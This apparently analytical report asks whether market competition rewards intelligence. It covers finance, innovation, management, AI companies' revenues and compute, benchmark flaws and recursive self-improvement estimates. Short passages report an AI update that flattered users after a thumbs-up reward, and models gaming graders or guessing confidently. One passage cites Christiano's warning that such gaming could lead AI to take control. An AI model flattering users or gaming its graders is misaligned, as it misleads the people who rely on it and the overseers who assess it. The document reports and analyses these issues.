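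The best-known argument that foolish investors can prosper concerns "noise traders", who act on worthless signals as if they were information. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) considers two assets that pay the same dividend for ever. One always costs 1. The other should cost 1 too, but its price moves with the mood of the noise traders. A well-informed investor could buy it when it is too cheap, but might have to sell when it is cheaper still. Well-informed investors therefore buy cautiously, and the price stays wrong. The risk also lowers the price, which raises the return to anyone who holds the asset. Noise traders who are too optimistic hold more of it, so they can earn more on average than well-informed investors, by bearing a risk that they created themselves. A second paper, *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991),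 argues that noise traders who have no effect on prices can eventually hold most of the wealth.

Blume and Easley reply that a high average return does not ensure survival. Suppose a million gamblers each have a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and a winning stake doubles. If they all bet everything on heads every round, their average wealth grows by 20 per cent a round. Another million gamblers divide their stakes 60 to 40, as Anna does, and their average wealth grows by only 4 per cent. After ten rounds, only about 6,000 of the reckless gamblers still have any money, but each of those has 1,024 times the original stake, so the reckless group is more than four times as rich as the careful one. After 30 rounds, probably none of the reckless gamblers has any money left.

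This is a good answer about the very long run, but the reckless group was ahead for a while. After ten rounds, the richest people would all be people who had bet everything every time. In an actual market, new gamblers also replace those who are ruined, just as each generation in the 1990 model includes new noise traders.

### What inventors find it worth inventing

Competition could still favour intelligence in machines by making it profitable to invent machines that think. The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that a rise in the relative price of an input, such as labour or capital, encourages inventions that use less of it. If clerks' wages rise, for example, more inventors will look for ways to save clerks' time.

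*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two opposing influences on inventors. The price effect encourages inventions that help scarce inputs, because the goods made with them are expensive, while the market size effect encourages inventions that help abundant inputs, because there are more users to sell to. The balance between them depends on how easily employers can replace one input with another. When replacement is easy, the market size effect can be strong enough that a larger supply of graduates leads to more inventions for graduates to use and eventually raises their relative wages. In that case, human skill and technology would reinforce each other, as the broad claim requires.

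The same incentives can lead inventors to replace thought. Suppose a country employs a million bookkeepers at £40,000 a year and 10,000 surgeons at £200,000. A machine that did a tenth of the bookkeepers' work would save up to £4 billion a year, and one that did a tenth of the surgeons' work would save up to £200 million. An inventor will probably work on bookkeeping, even though a surgeon's time costs five times as much. Mental work is attractive to automate when many people are paid to do similar tasks and employers can easily check the results.

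The incentive to automate jobs could produce thousands of narrow tools, since a machine that does bookkeeping needs no other skill. But if a machine could learn any office job, its market would be the combined wages of all office workers. Developers therefore have a reason to build general machines, as long as one general machine costs less than many narrow ones.

The most profitable direction for innovation is not always the best one for society. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, argues that inventors are drawn to products with high markups, meaning prices far above cost, and ignore harms and benefits to other people. Rough estimates suggest that the distortions can be large in industrial automation, health care and energy. Taxes can have a similar effect. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, put the effective tax rate at between 25.5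 and 33.5 per cent for labour, and at about 5 per cent for equipment and software after the reforms of 2017. Suppose a clerk would do a job for $100 and a machine would do it for $110. If tax adds 30 per cent to the cost of the clerk and 5 per cent to the cost of the machine, the employer would pay $130 for the clerk or $115.50 for the machine, and so chooses the machine, but the economy uses an extra $10 of resources for the same work. Such automation could spread because of how governments tax wages, even if the machines were no better than the people they replaced.

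### Winning by other means

Firms can also prosper because rivals cannot easily enter their market, which earns them extra income that economists call a rent. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimated that the average markup of American companies rose from 21 per cent above marginal cost in 1980 to 61 per cent in recent years. This evidence is ambiguous because a firm can have high markups by being better than its competitors or by being protected from them. If protection is the reason, selection has weakened, and a firm that reasons badly can last longer.

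Lobbying rewards intelligence, since good lobbyists are often very clever, but it uses that intelligence to move money from one group to another. In 2004 the American government temporarily let companies bring home foreign profits at a low tax rate. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, calculated that companies which had lobbied for the measure gained more than $220 for every dollar they spent on it. This campaign was probably unusually successful, so its return is no guide to the average. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, found that countries with a larger share of engineering students grew faster and those with a larger share of law students grew more slowly, though a comparison between countries cannot show that lawyers caused the slower growth.

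Competition for attention can improve a platform's software without helping its users to think. The platform needs skilled engineers and capable software to predict which posts people will respond to, but those responses may not reflect what people want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm picked for users with the latest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm, which ranked posts by how likely people were to respond to them, showed more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts it picked, so clicks and replies were a poor proxy for what they wanted.

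Even firms that hire intelligent people may not want them to use their intelligence freely. *A Stupidity-Based Theory of Organizations* (Alvesson and Spicer, 2012) describes "functional stupidity", in which employees stop questioning assumptions, do not ask for or give reasons, and think only about how to reach the goals they have been set. For example, a manager might introduce a restructuring because other companies have one, and the staff carry it out without asking what it is for. This is useful because people who don't argue about everything get more done and feel more certain about their work, but a serious problem may go unmentioned until it is too late. The paper illustrates its theory but does not measure how common the pattern is. The pattern does fit Alchian's account of firms that copy each other, and competition will not remove it as long as rivals are just as unreflective.

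### Test scores, wages and managers

If competition were making people more intelligent, we might expect test scores to rise. They did for most of the twentieth century, by about three IQ points a decade in many countries when researchers kept to an old scale, a rise known as the Flynn effect. Scores have since fallen in several rich countries. In *Flynn Effect and Its Reversal Are Both Environmentally Caused*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) studied the test results of Norwegian men called up for military service. Scores rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and fell for those born later. The same pattern appeared between brothers, so changes in which families have children cannot explain it. In Norway, at least, this is evidence against Land's suggestion that low birth rates among talented people caused the decline. Schooling, health and pastimes remain possible causes.

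More recent evidence is mixed. *Looking for Flynn Effects in a Recent Online U.S. Adult Sample* (Dworak, Revelle and Condon, 2023) examined almost 400,000 Americans who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores for verbal reasoning, matrix puzzles, and number and letter series fell, while scores for mentally rotating shapes rose. The test-takers were volunteers, so the kind of people taking part may have changed over time. The OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023*, which tested representative samples, found that average literacy improved significantly over about a decade in only two countries, Finland and Denmark, and stagnated or fell in the others.

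A defender of the broad claim can answer that competition may reward intelligence without producing more of it, just as high prices for old paintings don't increase their number. Wage data partly support this answer. *Returns to Skills around the World* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2015) compared workers in 23 countries. Workers whose numeracy was one standard deviation higher (for example, at about the 84th percentile rather than the 50th) earned about 18 per cent more on average, and 28 per cent more in the United States. The gap was smaller in countries with strong unions, strict job protection and large public sectors, as one would expect if competition raises the reward for skill.

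But above a certain wage, higher pay no longer goes with higher cognitive ability. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners*, compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on cognitive tests taken as conscripts. Scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The reward for cognitive skill can also fall over time. Castex and Dechter (2014), in *The Changing Roles of Education and Ability in Wage Determination*, found that test scores had a 30 to 50 per cent larger effect on young Americans' wages in the 1980s than in the 2000s, although the reward for formal education had risen.

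For firms, the best evidence concerns management. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which consultants gave free advice to randomly chosen plants at large Indian textile firms. They taught basic methods such as recording defects, tracking stock and maintaining machines before they broke down. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year, and because the plants were chosen at random, better management must have caused the gain. These methods had been standard elsewhere for decades, but the firms had not adopted them, mostly because they lacked the knowledge. Competition had not forced them to, partly because tariffs kept out foreign rivals.

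*Management Practices, Workforce Selection, and Productivity* (Bender, Bloom and colleagues, 2018) found that better-managed German manufacturers recruited and kept more capable workers. That selection, together with higher pay, accounted for just under 30 per cent of the link between management and productivity, so most of the advantage of good management came from something other than the quality of the staff.

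In *How Do You Find a Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of individual managers more directly. They repeatedly assigned managers at random to different teams to separate each manager's contribution from the team's skill. Good managers had about twice as much effect on a team's results as good workers, and people with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, tended to manage better. This is close to selection for intelligence in Sober's sense, because the experiment ruled out the possibility that successful teams had attracted cleverer managers. But people who volunteered to manage did worse than people chosen by lottery, partly because they overestimated their social skills. Employers who promote the keenest candidates could therefore pass over better managers.

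## What do AI companies and their investors actually pay for?

The AI industry sells machine intelligence, so competition there could reward intelligence more directly than it rewards the intelligence of a manager or trader. OpenAI and Anthropic compete to sell access to models that write software, answer questions and do office work. If the narrow claim is right, customers and investors should pay more for a more capable model. Developers should also be willing to give up some profit, or pass up a product that is easier to sell, for greater capability.

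### From money to capability

AI companies use investors' money to buy or rent chips. Researchers use the chips to try out methods and train models. Training reduces a model's error in predicting the next piece of a text. A model that predicts better usually scores higher on tests after further training on particular kinds of task. High scores attract customers and more investors, whose money pays for more chips.

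Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) measured one link in this chain in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula for the prediction error, L:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of words or word fragments it trains on. The computing needed is roughly proportional to N times D. With N at 70 billion and D at 1.4 trillion, the error is about 1.94. Ten times as much computing, divided evenly between a larger model and more text, lowers it to about 1.86. In the formula, no amount of computing can bring the error below 1.69, so the tenfold increase removes about 29 per cent of the removable error. The constants are out of date, and according to METR's (2026) *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, OpenAI's error has recently fallen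 much faster than such formulas suggest. But the formula shows why developers who relied on scale alone needed so much money for each further gain.

Developers also spend heavily on research that customers never see. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI used most of its computing in 2024 on experiments rather than on training the models it released or running them for customers. A company that only wanted to sell its existing product would have little reason to do this.

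Anthropic's rate of spending on computing roughly doubled between 2025 and the first half of 2026, but its revenue grew much faster. On 26 October, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies publish before they sell shares to the public. Huxiu's summary in Chinese, *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), reports that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 160 per cent of its revenue in 2025 and 48 per cent in the first half of 2026. Revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in those six months, so Anthropic spent about $7.3 billion on computing in the whole of 2025 and about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026.

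### Customers, lenders and suppliers

Customers now pay nearly all of Anthropic's costs but less than half of OpenAI's. In the table, the 2025 figures for OpenAI come from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which uses accounts made public by the press. Anthropic's second-quarter figures come from Huxiu, and the rest come from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

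| Company and period | Revenue | Operating result | Share of costs that revenue covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | −$20.9 billion | 38% |
| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | −$10.1 billion (adjusted) | 40% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | −$10.9 billion (adjusted) | 48% |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | 109% |
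| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | 97% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Anthropic counts all the sales it makes through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Adjusted figures usually leave out costs such as share-based pay. Anthropic's adjusted profit was 15 per cent of revenue in the third quarter, so its small loss does not show that it gave up profit for capability.

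Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic far above their present sales. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November, and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). These valuations are about 25 times OpenAI's annualised revenue that autumn and 21 times Anthropic's. The technology writer John Gruber argues in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (2026) that Anthropic's share sale makes sense only to someone who expects the company to build the first "godlike" superintelligence.

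Gruber's argument relies on Anthropic's reported net loss of $42 billion in 2025, which makes the company look further from profit than it was. About $34 billion of that loss came from notes and similar instruments whose accounting value rose as Anthropic became more valuable. An investor could expect ordinary profits from very fast growth without believing in superintelligence. The valuations therefore show that investors expect AI to earn a great deal of money, but not what kind of AI they expect to earn it.

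Borrowing is growing too. The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, to more than double their AI-related bond issues to over $305 billion in 2026. That is about 8 per cent of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Dina's *‘Not everybody always wins’* (2026) reports that, by the Bank's figures, total AI debt had already reached about $450 billion for the year by the start of October. Google also announced a plan to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

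The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Finance is circular when a supplier funds its own customer. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and the developer reports $10 billion of investment, although nobody outside the two companies has bought anything. If their shares rise as a result, both can raise more money. This can work well if customers arrive later, but if they don't, a loss at one company spreads to the other.

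OpenAI has a relationship of this kind with Microsoft, which is both a major shareholder and its largest supplier of computing. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The direction test asks whether intelligence itself earns the reward, so money from customers who use the model is better evidence than money from a supplier who will get it back.

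### Do buyers want the most capable model?

Buyers seem to respond when models improve. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the recovery in OpenAI's sales to demand for its newer models and business products. But The Straits Times also credits "aggressive price cuts" and a greater focus on agents, which carry out tasks for customers. The direction test requires a comparison at equal price and convenience, and OpenAI changed its models, prices and convenience at the same time. It is also unclear whether the growth lasted. Fortune (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

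Anthropic's third quarter is a rough comparison in the other direction. Its revenue grew by only 47 per cent, down from 144 per cent in the second quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, one of its main models, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If he is right, customers noticed differences in capability within months and moved their spending. But OpenAI was also cutting its prices, some customers objected to how Anthropic stored their data, and business use may dip in summer.

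Customers can move because few have committed to stay. About 83 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from charges for actual use. Anthropic's own commitments to buy compute run for years, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that they will squeeze the company if demand slows. Huxiu puts them at more than $530 billion over eight to ten years, and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Even the lower figure averages $53 billion to $66 billion a year, compared with Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion.

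A company in this position has a strong reason to keep its models ahead, because a better rival could take its customers while it still had to pay its costs. This is probably the clearest incentive supporting the narrow claim. It would weaken if most customers decided that last year's model was good enough and looked for the lowest price.

Amazon is betting that some of them already have. The Rundown AI (2026), in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, reports that Amazon's new model passed 65 per cent of the tasks on the company's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent at ten times the cost. Suppose an attempt costs $1 with Opus 5.5 and 10 cents with Ergo, and each failure costs the buyer F dollars in somebody's time. The average cost of a task is then

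Opus 5.5: 1 + 0.15F

Ergo: 0.10 + 0.35F

The two models cost the same when F is $4.50. Opus 5.5 is much cheaper if a programmer must spend half an hour on every failure, while Ergo is cheaper if failures do little harm. A buyer who can check results automatically could also try Ergo first and send only its failures, the hardest third of the tasks, to Opus 5.5. This would cost an average of 45 cents a task.

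So the market rewards capability, but mainly where errors are expensive. Amazon has an interest in both parts of the market, since it also has an agreement worth about $110 billion to supply Anthropic with computing. Ergo's other attractions are that customers can download it and run it themselves, and that Amazon presents it as an American alternative to Chinese models.

### Capability before sales

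Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, reportedly said that recursive self-improvement, or the ability of AI models to do AI research, was the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of making models that sell. This account comes from Tanay Jaipuria's post summarising a podcast from The Information, a technology news site. The introduction to Naam's (2026) *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* reproduces the post.

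This is a short paraphrase, and a researcher may see a company's priorities differently from its head of sales. But it fits with Brown's other interviews. Ten days earlier, he and Patel had discussed what recent progress in mathematics implies about automating AI research (Patel, 2026, *Noam Brown*). The paraphrase also fits with OpenAI's losses, since a company that put sales first could have spent less on the next model.

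Anthropic has similar plans. Mowshowitz reads its filing as saying that the core of the business is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He also concludes that the company would slow development of the most advanced models only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. Individual preferences may make little difference under such pressure. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, OpenAI's chief scientist hopes for a slowdown, while the company continues to report progress.

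But a company that puts research before sales this year may do so to sell more later. Ward and colleagues tested for intention by asking whether the delivery firm would still buy the software if its fuel savings were guaranteed. The equivalent question for Anthropic is whether it would still try to automate AI research if it were certain of staying ahead commercially. The reason it gives in its filing, that rivals would otherwise win, would no longer apply, though some of its staff might want to continue anyway, to cure diseases or out of curiosity. The narrow claim can be true in either case, but a company that explains its research as a way to beat competitors provides little support for the strong claim that the whole system is directed towards intelligence.

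OpenAI's decision to abandon video generation is weak evidence of whether it puts capability or sales first, because the decision may have served both equally well. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman says the company is betting on its core text models, which he expects to reach artificial general intelligence. OpenAI is also using those models to build a "superapp" that combines chat, coding and browsing, and it now earns most of its revenue from businesses.

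OpenAI chose revenue when it began to show advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called the idea "unsettling" and a "last resort" (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). By August the advertisements were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, about 2 per cent of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI gave up a preference about its product, and the money could help to pay for chips.

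### When safety gets in the way

Conflicts between capability and safety are a harder test, because a developer may have to weaken a model or keep it off the market. The Chinese company Moonshot weakened one. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Moonshot chose safety, but it gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, which had scored 33 per cent. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the models that anyone can download, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

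Anthropic limited access to a model without making it weaker. In April 2026 it released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model's hacking ability had suddenly improved. These organisations used it to find and repair flaws in their software. Epoch AI's (2026) *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though it was less clear that it was better at finding them. In June, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's current models, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), continue this arrangement. They are the same underlying model, but only approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can use the version with fewer restrictions.

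Anthropic gave up two months of general sales and some convenience for its customers, but it kept making its models more capable. This is relevant to the priority test, which is whether intelligence takes priority when it conflicts with other aims. Restrictions on who may use a model can reduce the profit from capability, and so weaken the incentive to build it. Here the safeguards strengthened that incentive, because they allowed Anthropic to sell a model it had first thought too dangerous to release widely.

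*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) describes a draft code that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A model that obeyed would lose points on any test that counts only finished tasks. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training, but plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. We won't know whether Microsoft puts control above capability in practice until doing so loses it an important customer or a place in the rankings.

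### What the tests reward

Developers need a measurable target because they cannot train a model to be intelligent in general, and buyers need measures to compare models. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, became a standard industry measure after OpenAI released it in 2024. Models had to repair faults in existing software, and automatic tests decided whether they had succeeded. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI (2026) recounts in *SWE-bench Verified*. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions.

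Because of these faults, a model that remembers an answer gets a score that overstates its ability, while one that finds a good answer of its own may get a score that understates it. When the leading models' scores are close, either fault can change their order, so a developer could climb the rankings without improving its model.

The industry responded by looking for better tests. Cognition, a company that makes coding tools, launched *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which measures whether the people who maintain a piece of software would accept a model's changes. That is much closer to what customers want. If developers cared only about high scores, they would have had little reason to abandon a test on which they all did well, though such a test also no longer helps any of them stand out.

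Even a sound test encourages a model to always guess if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this marking helps to explain why models state falsehoods so confidently. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If t is 0.75, a mistake loses three points. A model that is 60 per cent sure would then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it would do better to admit that it doesn't know.

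Leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, 2026). It put the rate at 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, 2026). A model with a low rate can still make as many mistakes as one with a high rate if it knows less. A model that knows 90 answers in 100 and guesses wrongly at half of the rest makes five mistakes, and so does a model that knows only 50 and guesses wrongly at a tenth of the rest. But a model can rank near the top on general ability and still often guess when it should admit ignorance, and a doctor or lawyer might prefer a slightly less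 knowledgeable model that rarely does so.

A score also depends on how long the model is allowed to think. In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Brown criticises the usual tables of results for ignoring this. Suppose one model solves 60 per cent of a set of problems in a minute and 65 per cent in an hour, while another solves 50 per cent in a minute and 80 per cent in an hour. A table that gives each model a minute ranks the first model higher, although the second is better for anyone who can wait an hour. The title of another of his interviews, The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, refers to the same problem.

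Users' approval is a proxy too, and in April 2025 it misled OpenAI. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened another reward that had limited flattery. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and most people in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. The company began to withdraw it three days later, after the flattery had become public.

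### Is a race for scores still a race for intelligence?

When a test is new, competing for high scores probably does push developers to build more intelligent models. Suppose a month of an engineer's work can raise a model's score by three points through better reasoning, or by one point through tricks that suit only that test. Even a developer who wants only a high score will then work on reasoning. Once the easy improvements are gone, a month's work on reasoning might add only half a point while tricks still add one, so the developer has reason to switch. New tests restore the incentive to improve reasoning, so competing for scores stays close to competing for intelligence as long as the industry replaces its tests often enough. Paying customers also help, because they bring problems that no developer has seen.

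The race still favours some abilities over others. A program can check in seconds whether software runs, but finding out whether business advice was wise may take years. Developers can therefore give models millions of graded attempts at programming but very few at long-term judgement. A race that mostly rewards quick-to-check answers could raise intelligence very unevenly, and Chollet's measure of intelligence, efficiency in acquiring new skills, could lag further behind.

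Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the method of training AI on human feedback, warned in November that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Forbes Australia, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He sees this as a reason to fear that AI could take control from people within three years. New tests may not solve the problem, because a model that has learned to work out what a grader rewards can use that skill on the next benchmark too, unlike an engineer's trick that works on only one.

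This skill would count as intelligence under the definition used here, because the model would be reaching a goal in situations it had never met. Christiano's warning is therefore compatible with the narrow claim. The industry's incentives could keep making machines more capable even as the machines became worse at what their buyers thought they were paying for. Buyers would stop paying if they found out, but the better the model was at satisfying graders, the harder it would be to find out.

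## Is AI improving AI fast enough to sustain the process?

OpenAI and Anthropic both want AI to do more of their research. The feedback test is whether the gains from this are large enough to keep progress accelerating, as the strong claim requires. People usually call such feedback recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what qualifies. A research note by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists the competing definitions. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy use the term whenever models' capabilities contribute to their improvement. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses it only if growth becomes faster than exponential, while Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it only if AI improves itself without human help.

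Recursive self-improvement began under Musk's definition as soon as engineers used language models to correct their training code, but it has not begun under Favaro and Clark's, because people still direct the research. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes an intermediate criterion. A system must help build a successor that can make a similar further improvement with less work, and the gains must continue from each system to the next.

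Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term and look instead for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which the growth rate keeps rising without additional researchers or chips.

### How better algorithms lead to more

Cunningham and colleagues apply the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of invention to algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when developers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model that matches the prediction error of GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year on average. But this figure covers one old and easy target, and laboratories were hiring researchers and buying chips throughout, so it does not show that the improvements sped each other up.

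In Jones's model, efficiency improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ is at most one, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the number of researchers stays fixed, the feedback elasticity is 1 − β. This is below one whenever ideas become harder to find, so the growth rate falls unless the number of researchers keeps growing. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors put the elasticity well below one. Without help from other loops, past progress in software and AI algorithms also falls short of the threshold.

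AI adds what Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help people find better algorithms. Suppose that 1 − β is 0.4, that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes models 0.8 per cent more capable, and that a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.5 per cent. The loop then adds 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, to 1 − β, for a total elasticity of 0.8, and growth still slows. If models became better at research and the discovery figure rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the total would be 1.04 and growth would accelerate by itself.

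Revenue creates further feedback loops. More capable models bring in more money, which their developers can spend on chips for training, for experiments or for running AI researchers. In principle, an economy could accelerate this way without finding any better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues leave these loops out of their estimate because the loops work more slowly, so the estimate may understate the total feedback.

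The same paper describes ways in which acceleration could be real but limited. AI may become very good at improving algorithms, because a program can quickly check the results, but remain mediocre at work that takes longer to judge. AI research would then speed up, but intelligence would rise much less because it requires breadth. Progress could also come in a "growth spurt" that then ends. For example, if software uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed, and further progress has to come from elsewhere.

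### A threshold of 15 per cent

To estimate the strength of the core loop, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that 1 per cent more effort eventually makes algorithms about 1 per cent more efficient. For one doubling of efficiency to lead to another, a gain of 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, so each point must add about 15 per cent, compounded continuously. Anthropic would have met this condition if replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8, which scores one point more, had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

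The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

A doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, which at 9 per cent a point increases research effort by nearly half. That eventually makes algorithms nearly 50 per cent more efficient, which adds another 2.5 points and increases effort by a further quarter. The rounds keep shrinking until the effect runs out, by which point the original doubling has become nearly a fivefold gain. Each round, measured in ECI points, is about 56 per cent as large as the one before, so the loop's strength on this estimate is 0.56.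 A strength of one would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

Small changes in the inputs can alter the conclusion. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would make the loop half as strong. But algorithmic progress may be tenfold a year rather than threefold, according to one recent estimate. If research effort still only tripled, the loop's strength would be 1.18, above the threshold. The average could also hide a recent change. If AI gave no help over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight, the loop's strength would be 1.13 today. Cunningham and colleagues call their estimate rough and think the loop is getting stronger.

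Their estimate avoids one problem with elasticities, which usually depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. If Epoch doubled the number of points on its scale, each point would be worth half as much research effort, and the strength of the loop would stay the same.

### What laboratories report about their own work

Favaro and Clark's *When AI builds itself* (2026) includes some of Anthropic's internal figures, which Cunningham and colleagues draw on. In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code a day to Anthropic's software as in 2024. More code does not necessarily mean more progress. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code and the other half deciding what to write and checking the results. If every useful change still needs as much deciding and checking, they could finish only twice as many useful changes even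 if AI wrote the code instantly. An eightfold rise therefore suggests either that AI also sped up the other work or that much of the extra code is less useful. For example, engineers might now test many more ideas without finding good ones more often.

Favaro and Clark also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better than the humans' 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. This comparison is more relevant to the feedback test, because choosing what to try next is a large part of research, but it does not measure how much sooner the next model arrives.

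The fourfold productivity gain is self-reported, and people's opinions of their own work can be badly wrong. In a controlled study, METR researchers (2025) found that AI made experienced programmers slower. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also calls the evidence of acceleration from that model "extremely limited".

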